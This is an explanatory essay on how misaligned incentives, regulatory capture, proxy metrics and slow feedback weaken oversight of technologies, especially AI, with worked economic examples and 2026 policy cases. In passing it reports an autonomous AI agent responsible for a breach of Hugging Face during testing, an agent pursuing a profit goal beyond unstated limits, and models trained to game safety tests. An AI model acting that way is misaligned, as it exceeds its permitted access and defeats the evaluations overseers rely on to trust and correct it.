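# How Misaligned Incentives and Organisational Failure Weaken the Oversight of Powerful Technologies, AI in Particular

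## What it takes to oversee a powerful technology

Overseeing a technology means watching how it affects people and stepping in when it causes harm. Aircraft, medicines, nuclear reactors and banks have overseers, some inside the firms and some in government, and companies and governments are now setting up similar oversight for artificial intelligence (AI). The people whom oversight protects seldom do the work themselves. Voters delegate it to legislators, who delegate it to agencies, which depend heavily on what companies tell them. Researchers in economics, public administration and accident investigation have studied for decades how such chains of delegation fail, mostly in fields unrelated to AI.

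Oversight capacity is the ability to notice that a technology is doing harm or may do so, decide how to respond, and get the harm corrected. An overseer who lacks one of these abilities gets little use out of the other two.

### Noticing, deciding, correcting

If every restaurant in a town hired and paid its own hygiene inspector, inspections could fail in three ways. The inspector might never look behind the freezer. She might find mouse droppings there and decide that a friendly word is enough. Or she might write a critical report, only to find that nobody but the owner can shut the kitchen. Diners would get the same meal in each case, but the town would need to fix a different problem.

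Real organisations fail at each of these points. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a model that American healthcare providers used to pick out high-risk patients for care. Its developers used each patient's healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underrated their needs. The developers were aware of the risk of bias but did not notice that using costs had hidden it.

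Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank identified a danger when their stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, but they responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, bond sales at a loss set off the run that destroyed the bank. A better-known case of a warning that didn't change the decision is the space shuttle Challenger, which was launched in the cold against engineers' advice. Correction can also fail after people have seen the need for it and agreed on the work. The US Navy planned an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, then cut safety-critical work from it to get the vessel back to sea sooner. The *Scorpion* was later lost, but investigators never settled why, so the case shows how correction gets dropped under pressure but proves nothing about the consequences.

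Kroll and colleagues distinguish between allowing staff to raise a concern and agreeing beforehand to treat that concern as decisive, a difference that descriptions of "safety culture" tend to blur. An organisation that does only the first argues the matter afresh each time. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviewers without a veto among the typical symptoms in AI development, though this is an observed pattern, not a count of firms.

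### The chain of delegation

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent has its own interests and nearly always knows things about the task that the principal cannot easily check. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article that applies this theory to AI, distinguishes two forms of this information asymmetry. The first exists before the principal picks an agent, as when a job candidate knows her own failings better than the employer does, and it leads to a problem economists call adverse selection. The second remains after she is hired, when the employer cannot tell whether she did the work well, and it leads to moral hazard.

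The principal can always tighten control, but only by giving up part of what made delegation worthwhile. A diner who checks the kitchen himself before every meal has no use for an inspector. The costs of delegation, which economists call agency costs, usually rise as the task becomes more complex and as the agent gets more discretion. For AI the chain looks roughly like this:

| Principal | Agent | What the agent knows and the principal cannot cheaply check |
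|---|---|---|
| The public | Legislature | What the wording of a bill will do in practice, and who asked for it |
| Legislature | Regulator | Which cases officials opened, approved or dropped, and why |
| Regulator | Company, through its board | What unreleased models can do and what the company's own tests found |
| Board | Managers | Which warnings they set aside to keep a launch date |
| Managers | Safety staff | How thorough the tests were and which doubts never reached the report |
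| Board and, at one remove, the public | Outside auditors | How much they could see and how hard they looked |
| Company and users | Deployed AI system | How it reached a result, so far as anyone can extract that at all |

The vocabulary fits some rows better than others. A regulator does not hire the company it regulates, and the board also answers to shareholders, who want a return on their money. Lawyers define "agent" more strictly than economists do. Kolt points out that even the relationship between shareholders and directors is not "true agency" under the standard American restatement of agency law. The looser economic sense is enough here because the problem comes from the gap in interests and information, whatever the legal form.

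Near the top of the chain, the public sometimes cannot read the task its agents have taken on. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal review of the most capable AI models. Three months later, a coalition of advocates asked him to publish the order's underlying voluntary framework, which the government had kept confidential (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Delays also occur between legislature and regulator. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of AI chips, had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had yet shipped. A House committee chairman released the records six months later, on 19 November.

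A regulator usually knows less about an AI model than the company that built it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical paper on designing tests for AI providers, treats this information asymmetry under uncertainty as the core challenge of regulating AI. Regulators also have less time with a model. Trump's June executive order provides for a month of access to an advanced model before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), while the developer has had access since training began.

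The newest American arrangement for oversight inside AI companies is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI firms had signed up to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor. The committee is a sensible answer to the information problem because it gives directors a source of information other than the managers they are supposed to supervise. But the signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, and they will work out standards among themselves. That appears to leave each company to choose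 its own inspector, much as in the imaginary town.

The agent at the bottom of the chain is an AI agent, software that plans and carries out long tasks with little human involvement. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies work on such agents. Financial rewards and penalties may not change how a program does its task, and a human supervisor may be unable to follow actions taken at great speed and scale. Human agents also have a legal duty to tell the principal what the principal would want to know. It is hard to see how this duty would apply to an AI agent, because nobody can yet say reliably what one "knows".

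### Three weaknesses

If the inspector whom the restaurants pay closes kitchens, her clients will hire somebody else. Nobody has to bribe her, and she may sincerely believe she is fair. But her incentives are misaligned with the diners' interests, and over time lenient inspectors will get most of the business. Kroll and colleagues describe a subtler form of the same weakness, in which staff carry out risk management activities as ends in themselves. In the restaurant example, the inspector would fill in every box on a form that no longer has much to do with the kitchen.

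Suppose the town grows suspicious, so it publishes the number of inspections each inspector completes and pays a bonus for a high total. The total is a proxy measure, a number the town uses because it cannot directly measure what it cares about, which is safe food. The inspector now raises her total by making shorter visits and favouring small cafés over hotel kitchens. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for changing it.

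In an essay adapted from his book *The Tyranny of Metrics*, Muller (2018) calls the outlook behind such schemes metric fixation. Its main components are the beliefs that numerical indicators can and should replace judgement based on experience, and that the best way to motivate people is to reward and penalise them based on their measured performance. The book adds the condition that people hold on to these beliefs "despite their unintended negative consequences", as quoted in a review in strategy+business, *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*. Muller's examples include police officers who record serious crimes as minor ones when promotion depends on the crime rate, and surgeons who turn away difficult patients once their success rates become public.

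Muller does not object to measurement as such. When a police department uses crime reports for diagnosis, such as deciding where to send its cars, officers have little reason to falsify them. The trouble starts when managers use the same reports to reward and punish. There is also a fair case for numbers, and Muller acknowledges its appeal. Judgement can hide prejudice, and a public body without targets may come to serve its own employees. As a reviewer noted in the Kirk Center's *The Tyranny of Metrics*, businesses took to metrics partly because principal-agent theory had taught them that owners could not trust managers without tight monitoring. The first two weaknesses are therefore linked, because the standard remedy for misaligned incentives is a common source of metric fixation. But a town that abandons its metrics must go back to relying on the inspector's word.

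The third weakness is slow feedback. Food poisoning can take hours to weeks to appear. By then the diner has eaten in several places and probably reports nothing. By the time a doctor or health official connects the cases, the inspector may have passed the same kitchen twice more. Feedback delay is the time from a harmful event to its detection, then to a decision and then to a correction, and any of these stages can be slow. During the delay, a careless inspector faces no consequences, and a conscientious one does not learn which of her habits let the bacteria through. Worse, every month without a reported illness looks like evidence that the shortcuts were safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her study of the Challenger launch, called the result the normalisation of deviance.

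### Power and will

Overseers also fail because they lack the legal power to act, which no reorganisation would fix. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down one of the most powerful AI systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee. The White House had by then created a Super Intelligence Force, but its head's job, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, is to develop plans for responding to AI-enabled threats, and companies are not obliged to follow such plans.

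A law's wording can also leave gaps in the powers it grants. Lieu introduced the bill in response to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models was responsible. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as worded might not have covered it.

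Oversight also takes political will, and those who could act prefer not to. An earlier draft of the June order gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump put off signing that draft after the industry objected, according to a consultant, Craig McDonogh, cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The signed version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector". Voters seem to want something firmer. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. He favours stronger rules himself, but notes that without the president's agreement, a bill needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

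Actual cases are not always so easy to classify. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, on suspicion of smuggling chips. Drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, Lau and colleagues write that Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents and that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in November 2026. The department says that it followed proper procedure; lawmakers complain that it should have acted earlier. Officials had the power to restrict the company and already suspected smuggling. Outsiders cannot tell whether the delay came from ordinary caution, a clumsy handover between agencies or reluctance at the top, and each would call for a different remedy.

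### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the theory about incentives comes from the economics of organisation. Kolt traces the classic statement to a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling on the costs of separating owners from managers. Scholars of public administration have collected the evidence on targets in schools, hospitals and police forces. Safety science grew out of the study of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its practitioners look at the whole system of people, rules and machines, because an accident can happen even when every component works as designed.

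These fields produce different kinds of evidence, with different weaknesses. An economist can use a formal model to show that sensible people would neglect oversight under stated assumptions, even if nobody acts in bad faith, but not to show how often those assumptions hold. An experimenter can change one thing, such as who pays the auditor, and see what follows, though usually with small stakes and over a short time. Administrative data cover thousands of real inspections or arrests, but an officer who records a burglary as a lesser offence also corrupts the data a researcher would use to detect the misreporting.

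Official inquiries can examine an organisation from the inside, through its documents and the testimony of its staff, which few other methods can do. But they begin after a disaster, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that accident research often works in retrospect. An investigator who studies only failures cannot tell how many organisations with the same bad habits never had an accident. AI incident records can establish that something happened, but not how often such things happen, because the number of entries depends on who chose to disclose. Tests and audits show how a system behaved under set conditions, and staffing records show how many posts an agency filled, but neither shows whether anyone acted on what the testers or the staff found. To learn that, researchers mostly have to interview or survey the people involved, and those with a grievance or a reputation to protect may be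 the most willing to answer.

Researchers disagree about how much of the older evidence applies to AI. Kroll and colleagues hold that AI systems are not especially novel or hard to assess and that developers are repeating mistakes other industries have already made. Kolt expects incentives, monitoring and enforcement to be much less effective when the agent is a machine. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the chain. From the voter down to the safety team, the agents are people in organisations, with careers and deadlines, so findings about bankers or aircraft engineers plausibly apply to them. Evidence about how people respond to pay and punishment is much less useful for understanding the deployed system itself.

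## Incentive models: why an overseer may fail to oversee

Economists model oversight by specifying what each party wants, can see and can do, and then working out what self-interested parties would choose. The simplest models have two parties, an employer and an employee.

### Shipping and safety

Most early models of delegation gave the agent a single task. The employer could not see how hard she worked, so he paid her for results. The main drawback was that results depend partly on luck, and most people dislike risking their salary. These models implied that bonuses should be common and often large. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why they are not, and why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well.

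Most jobs involve several tasks, and employers can measure some of them much better than others. In a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Both sides could be right, because a bonus makes people work harder and also shifts their attention towards the tasks it rewards. Economists call this the multitask problem.

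In this model, an employee adds effort to a task until the burden of doing more equals the benefit to her. If her tasks compete for the same time and energy, doing more of one makes each unit of the other more burdensome. So when her employer raises the pay for task A, she does more of A and less of B. He can offset this by raising the pay for B as well, if he can measure it. Otherwise, he can use pay to encourage B only by paying less for A.

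An illustration with invented numbers makes this concrete. An employee at a software company divides her effort between shipping new features, *s*, and safety work, *c*. The effort costs her (s² + c²)/2 + 0.5sc, in the same units as her pay. The last term makes the two tasks compete. The company counts what she ships and pays her *b* per unit. It cannot measure safety work and pays nothing for it, but she cares about safety and values each unit at 0.5 without any prompting. She sets the gain from one more unit of each task equal to its cost:

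- for shipping, b = s + 0.5c
- for safety, 0.5 = c + 0.5s

Solving the two equations gives s = (b − 0.25)/0.75 and c = (0.5 − 0.5b)/0.75, for any bonus between 0.25 and 1. To compare bonuses, suppose a unit of shipping and a unit of safety are each worth 1 to the company. The total gain is the value of her work to the company, plus her satisfaction from the safety work, minus the cost of her effort. The bonus payment isn't counted because it only moves money from the company to her.

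| Bonus per unit shipped | Shipping | Safety | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.625 |
| 0.50 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.625 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

A bonus of 1 pays the employee the full value of each shipped unit, which would be right if shipping were her only task. Here it is the worst bonus in the table, because she gives up safety work altogether. The best bonus is 0.5, and it would fall to 0.4 if a unit of safety were worth 1.2 to the company. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, the bonus should also be smaller when the number of shipped units depends partly on luck and the employee dislikes risk.

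Even the best bonus is a poor substitute for measuring safety. If the company could measure safety work and paid 1 per unit for both tasks, the employee would still ship 1/3 of a unit but would do four times as much safety work, and the total gain would be 1.17. Nobody in this example is careless or dishonest. The company values safety as highly as shipping, and the employee values it enough to work on it without pay.

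Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the extreme case with a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no such care is worth nothing to her. If the contractor can switch his effort freely between punctuality and care, the best contract pays a fixed fee, even if he doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time. The result depends on an assumption that earlier models left out, that people enjoy working up to a point and, on a fixed wage, will divide that effort as the employer asks. If people worked only for a bonus, a contractor on a fixed fee would do nothing.

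Whether the tasks compete also matters. If they help each other, for instance because pupils with sound basic skills are easier to teach to think, the employer should pay more for the measured task. Some safety work at AI companies may be like this, since a test that reveals dangerous behaviour may also catch ordinary faults that would annoy customers. But if the same engineers must finish the tests and meet the launch date, the tasks compete for their time.

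Pay is only one of an employer's tools. An employer can also restrict activities that compete with the job, which is why an office worker on a fixed wage may face more rules about personal business than a salesperson on commission. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be better to give easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. This is a reasonable argument for a separate safety team on fixed pay, although such a team still needs the authority to stop a launch.

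Ownership also changes incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where a franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus. The franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, so he has a reason not to damage it to raise this month's sales. A product manager who expects to change employers before any harm appears lacks that reason. The model best fits pay over short periods, such as a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and harm from an AI system may take longer to appear.

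Part of the problem also arises with AI agents. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The profit is easy to measure, but the instruction leaves out limits that the user took for granted, such as which platforms the agent may use and when it should ask for consent. As in the teacher's case, what the user measures differs from what she wants. But the rest of the model depends on the cost of effort, which has no obvious counterpart in software.

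### Paying for silence

In the multitask model, the employer deals with the employee directly, but oversight usually involves somebody in between. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole added this person to the standard model, giving it three parties: a principal, an agent, and a supervisor who gathers information about the agent. Here they can be the public, a company and a regulator.

The regulator sometimes finds evidence that the company wants to hide from the public. She can pass it on or report that she found nothing, but she cannot forge evidence. The public sees only her report, and a report that she found nothing proves little, because an honest regulator would write the same when there was nothing to find. The company can therefore pay her to hide what she finds.

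Suppose disclosure would cost the company 100, so it would pay up to 100 to prevent it. Secret payments lose some of their value because the parties may have to use middlemen or disguise the money as something less useful than cash, and they risk exposure. If 40% is lost, at most 60 can reach the regulator, so the public must offer her at least 60 for reporting the evidence. If it offers only 30, the company can get 31 to her at a cost of about 52, which leaves both of them better off and the public uninformed.

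In general, the reward must at least equal the company's stake multiplied by the share of a secret payment that survives the transfer. The public can raise the reward, make secret payments harder, or reduce the stake. With a stake of 100, a reward of 30 would be enough if 70% of the payment were lost in the transfer. The same reward would be enough with the original loss of 40% if disclosure cost the company only 50.

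Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole used this structure to analyse regulatory agencies in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), with Congress as the principal. They found that guarding against capture requires reducing interest groups' stakes in regulation, which weakens regulated firms' incentives to cut costs. An electricity company that keeps every dollar it saves gains a great deal if the regulator hides how cheaply it could operate. A company that simply recovers its costs gains much less from the regulator's silence, but it also has less reason to save. Protection against capture therefore leaves the public with higher costs, even if no official would ever have taken money from the company.

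Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, is an older idea than this model. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the theory and evidence, begins with the approach of George Stigler and Sam Peltzman, who treated regulation as something interest groups compete for. A few firms with a lot to gain organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little, so the firms tend to get their way. This explains who wants to influence an agency and why they often succeed, but it explains little of what happens inside the agency. The three-party model adds the regulator's decision about what to pass on.

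In the published version of Laffont and Tirole's *The politics of government decision-making*, an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation under which Congress knows little about the industry. The working version rejects the idea that an agency simply goes to the group willing to pay the most. A regulator who can hide evidence but not forge it can help a group only by keeping Congress uninformed. A company that gains from this can pay her to hide evidence, while a consumer group that would gain from Congress knowing more can at best pay her to do her job. If this carries over to AI, a developer that wants to hide its own safety test results has an advantage over opponents with just as much money.

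Later papers suggest that the cost of guarding against collusion depends on the setting. In the model in Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000), the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor monitors effort and reports hard information, which she cannot invent. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives the share lost in the transfer from how much the colluding parties dislike risk, and finds that it depends on the size of the stake, so the 40% in the example would change whenever the 100 did.

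A company may also prefer to pay the supervisor not to look in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information without much effort or expense. That condition looks doubtful for AI, because testing an advanced model thoroughly takes scarce experts and a lot of computing. A regulator who looks less hard therefore saves herself trouble, and outsiders will struggle to tell a light inspection from an honest one that found nothing.

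### A job as the payment

A job offer may be a better way than a bribe to reward a lenient regulator. Suppose a job at the company would pay an official 40 a year more than her current one, and she would expect to keep it for five years. If she thinks going easy on the company would raise her chance of being hired from 10% to 40%, leniency is worth 0.3 × 200, or 60, to her, as much as the largest bribe could deliver in the earlier example. She has this incentive before anyone offers her anything, and if the company hires her, it also gets several years of work for its money.

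De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, model this exchange over time. A company that promises an official a bribe might not pay once it has the favour, and other officials cannot see whether it paid. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that hiring former officials, which others can see, signals a company's commitment to reward friendly regulators and so makes collusion easier to sustain. The parties need no explicit agreement, since the practice can become an industry norm. Ordinary anti-corruption measures then do little, because there is no bribe or explicit promise for investigators to find.

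A waiting period between the two jobs would make leniency less attractive. If it shortened the official's time at the company from five years to three, leniency would be worth 36 to her rather than 60. But it would also make the agency a worse place to work for people with sought-after skills, and an agency that oversees AI needs such people.

The hope of a job in industry does not always make officials lenient. Companies also hire officials for their knowledge, which an official may show by asking hard questions. She may even favour complicated rules, since companies pay well for people who understand them. The effect depends on what officials think future employers reward. A record of former officials moving into industry is therefore weak evidence of capture unless somebody compares their decisions with those of colleagues who stayed.

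Companies can influence officials through threats as well as rewards, and Dal Bó's review covers models of both. A company that threatens to ruin an official's reputation pays nothing if the threat works. A company may also supply the agency with information selected to support its case. Models based on rewards describe this poorly, as they do the way people who attend the same meetings and read the same reports slowly come to share an outlook.

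### Who complains about a lenient decision

An overseer can drift towards leniency even if nobody offers her anything. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) starts from the fact that superiors in large bureaucracies cannot check every case, so they wait for complaints. This works well in a shop, where customers who get bad service ask for the manager. It works badly when officials decide who gets something that everyone wants, because people complain when they are wrongly refused a benefit but not when they wrongly receive one.

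In Prendergast's model, an official studies a case and reaches a view, which is right with some probability. Her superior investigates a share of the cases and penalises her if she got one wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that she is right 80% of the time and believes an applicant should be refused. If she refuses, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong, the applicant complains, the superior investigates and she is penalised. If she approves against her own judgement, there is an 80% chance that the approval is a mistake, but nobody complains. If the superior spot-checks only 10% of unchallenged approvals, the official's risk of a penalty is 8%, so approving is safer for her than refusing.

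In Prendergast's model, the overseer will refuse honestly only if the chance that she is wrong, multiplied by the rate at which her superior investigates complaints, is no greater than the chance that she is right, multiplied by the rate at which he checks unchallenged approvals. In this example, he would have to check at least 25% of those approvals. He has little reason to do so if he thinks only about catching errors, because most unchallenged approvals are correct. Prendergast shows that when the cost of investigating rises with the square of the rate, the rates that catch errors most efficiently always violate the condition.

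His remedy is to ignore some legitimate complaints and check more of the cases that drew no complaint. With those costs, the best policy for an official who is right 80% of the time is to investigate about 95% of complaints and 24% of unchallenged approvals. For an official who is right only 60% of the time, the figures are about 79% and 53%. The superior should ignore a larger share of valid complaints against a less competent official, because she has more to fear from complaints and is more tempted to give in. Under the best available policy, the superior also intervenes more often and corrects fewer mistakes than under the simple one.

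When superiors rely on complaints, officials drift towards leniency unless the superiors correct for this. If they do, the agency seems slow and unresponsive to complaints, and on average it refuses applicants more often than it would if officials could be trusted to report honestly. Prendergast cites press reports that American tax auditors became timid after Congress tightened oversight of the tax agency. These reports fit his argument but don't establish it.

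A regulator approving AI models would face the problem acutely. If she blocks or delays a model, its developer knows at once and has lawyers to contest the decision. If she approves a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to complain, and the people it eventually harms may never connect the harm with her decision. Prendergast's model understates the regulator's difficulty because it assumes that an investigation always uncovers the truth, so nobody bothers to complain about a correct decision, whereas in practice companies do, sometimes successfully.

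Complaints can still improve oversight. Prendergast's earlier paper, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002), found that feedback improves decisions when the people who give it want the same thing as the principal, and can make matters worse when they do not. A patient who reports a faulty diagnostic tool mostly wants what the public wants, but a manufacturer protesting against the tool's recall may not.

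The problem can also arise without formal penalties. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes a model in which a regulator samples the water above and below a factory and must choose between a tough and a generous decision, knowing that her test may mislead her. An evaluator then judges whether she is good at her job. If the evaluator hears mainly about mistakes that the company protests, a regulator who cares about her reputation has reason to avoid that kind of mistake. A ban on bribes would not help, because no bribes are involved.

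### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Complaints are one of many proxy measures. In the mid-1970s, three authors made different points about how such measures fail, and later writers often merge these points into a single law.

Central bankers had observed stable statistical relationships involving the money supply and hoped to use them to steer the economy. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that any such regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The relationships had reflected how banks and borrowers behaved under the old policy, and that behaviour changed when the policy changed, without anyone needing to cheat. The familiar version about measures in general is a 1997 paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

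Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a numerical social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to distort the work it was supposed to monitor. The distortion is the more serious problem. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers. The scores became useless, and the pupils missed the lessons they would otherwise have had.

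Steven Kerr's 1975 management article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, criticises organisations that reward something other than what they want. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. Even if the publication count is accurate, managers are at fault for choosing to reward what they could easily see and count. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is in effect a mathematical account of this folly, and it also shows that a manager who cannot reward B may do best to reward A less.

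These three problems call for different remedies in a system of oversight. A regulator facing Goodhart's problem has to expect past correlations to break down under her own rules. If she faces Campbell's problem, she should be slow to attach rewards to the indicator, or should keep a second measure that nobody is rewarded for improving. If she faces Kerr's problem, she needs to change what she rewards, because better data would not solve it.

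A measure can also mislead even when nobody reacts to it, because scores contain random noise. Suppose a product's score is the sum of its true quality and independent noise, and that the two have equal variance. If the average score among a large number of products is 70 and one product scores 90, the best guess is that half of its 20-point lead reflects quality and half reflects luck. If the testers repeated the test with fresh noise, they should expect the product to score about 80. If the noise had three times the variance of quality, they should expect about 75.

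The fraction stays the same however extreme the winner is, so the disappointment grows in absolute terms as the competition becomes harder. A buyer who picks the top scorer of a thousand will usually overestimate it by more points than one who picks the best of ten. The same applies to a company that tries many versions of an AI model and releases the one with the best safety score, even if every test was honest. A fresh test of the chosen version removes this error but not the effect of deliberate gaming, since a developer who has trained a model to suit a particular kind of test may get a high score every time.

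### Duty and professional pride

Many inspectors, auditors and engineers chose their work because they care about it and would be ashamed to sign a false report. Most do not routinely weigh what they could gain by staying silent. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled this kind of motivation formally in 2005. In their model, organisations such as schools, charities and public agencies have a mission, and staff who share it work well without large bonuses, so an employer who recruits such people can spend less on incentives.

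The objection is sound, and the models can accommodate it. In the shipping example, the employee's concern for safety was worth 0.5 per unit to her. If she cared twice as much, she would no longer abandon safety at a bonus of 1, but would do 2/3 of a unit of each task. At a bonus of 0.5, she would do a full unit of safety work, so the larger bonus would still reduce her safety work by a third. Her conscience increases the amount of safety work she does at every bonus, but the bonus still draws her effort away from safety.

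Conscience has a larger effect in the three-party model. If hiding evidence would trouble the regulator as much as losing 25, the public needs to offer her a reward of only 35 instead of 60. If it would trouble her more than losing 60, she needs no reward. An agency with many such people could function adequately with modest pay and few controls, though someone who knew only the theory of capture would wrongly expect it to fail.

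Oversight also depends on what people take pride in. Besley and Ghatak's argument relies on a match between an organisation's mission and that of its staff, but somebody who joins an AI company because she believes in the technology may match its mission well and still regard safety reviews as an obstacle. The same goes for an official who entered government to promote innovation. Both could be lenient without a bribe or a bonus, and without thinking of themselves as captured.

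None of these models shows how often bonuses displace safety work, job offers keep people quiet or complaints make officials lenient. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence for their general account of pay and measurement, but it comes from electronics sales, a setting far from safety work. The best predictor of whether an electronics firm employed its own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. In a collection of studies on capture, Moss and Carpenter write that the older and more extreme diagnoses no longer have compelling evidence behind them, and that capture varies in degree and in kind. Researchers have tested several of the models' predictions in experiments and against inspection records. The quantities that decide the outcome in a particular agency, such as how much an official values a future job or how much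 her conscience would trouble her, are much harder to observe.

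## Models of slow feedback and learning

Most of the incentive models ignore how long it takes for an overseer's decision to produce a result and a reward. In practice, she may wait years to learn whether she decided well, while people go on using the technology. Organisation theorists and safety scientists have modelled what happens in the meantime.

### Three delays, one sum

Suppose a company releases a diagnostic tool with a hidden fault. Doctors take six months to notice the harm, the regulator takes four months to order a recall, and hospitals take two months to replace the tool. If doctors use it on 10,000 new patients a month, 120,000 people have been through it by the end. For steady growth, the rule is:

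people exposed = new users per month × (detection + decision + correction)

Saving a month at any stage spares 10,000 people from exposure. If the regulator cut her four months to a day, 80,000 people would still be exposed, because the other two stages take eight months. Doubling the rate of spread exposes as many people as doubling the delay, so an agency can fall behind without becoming any slower.

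The formula understates the harm in two common situations. The first is when each patient keeps using the faulty tool and suffers a little more every month, so doubling the delay quadruples the total harm. The second is when the number of users grows exponentially, as it does for many technologies. If it doubles every six months, it quadruples during a one-year delay, and if it doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold.

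A technology can also change while its overseers deliberate. If the company replaces the tool every four months, a remedy that arrives after a year applies to a version three generations old. The fault may have disappeared by then, or it may have changed into a form that the remedy does not fix.

Shortening one stage of feedback can lengthen another. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, compare organisations whose departments depend closely on each other with organisations that keep their departments separate. In the first, a mistake quickly affects everyone, so people notice it early but struggle to trace its cause. Separate departments make the cause easier to find, but the rest of the organisation may never hear of the mistake. For example, a support team may help each customer who complains about an AI product, so the engineers see no reason to change the model.

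### What a clean record proves

If every rocket launch carries a 2% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 launches without a disaster is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger accident. An engineer should therefore expect a record like this even at a 2% risk per launch.

She can also ask how large a risk her record rules out. By convention, statisticians take as the upper bound the risk *p* at which a clean record of *n* trials would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small risks, *p* is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 24 clean launches, the upper bound is about 12%. She would need about 150 clean launches to lower it to 2%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

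A failure is much more informative than a success. If she starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk is 2% or 0.1%, 24 clean launches should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only 61%. A disaster on the next launch should cut it to about 7%.

This arithmetic assumes that every trial tests the same risk. Launches in warm weather provide little evidence about the risk of a launch in the cold. For an AI system, a million harmless conversations count towards *n* only if the dangerous circumstances could have arisen in them. If a harm requires a user with rare skills and bad intentions, *n* is the number of such users, which the company probably does not know.

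Organisations tend to infer more safety from a clean record than the statistics justify. Levinthal and March argue that learning from experience is short-sighted in three ways: it favours the near future over the distant one, the immediate surroundings over the wider system, and successes over failures. "Experience rarely generates a rare event," they write, and they conclude that it probably makes nuclear safety engineers overconfident and, by the same reasoning, scientists underconfident about major discoveries. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure anyone's confidence.

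Promotion makes the problem worse. If 100 managers each oversee 24 launches with a 2% risk of disaster per launch, about 62 will finish with a clean record and 38 with at least one disaster, though all ran the same risk. If the company promotes from the 62, its leaders will never have seen a launch go wrong, which Levinthal and March call under-sampling failure. Like most successful people, these leaders will credit their skill more than their luck. The managers who had disasters could correct that impression, but they have lost their influence or left.

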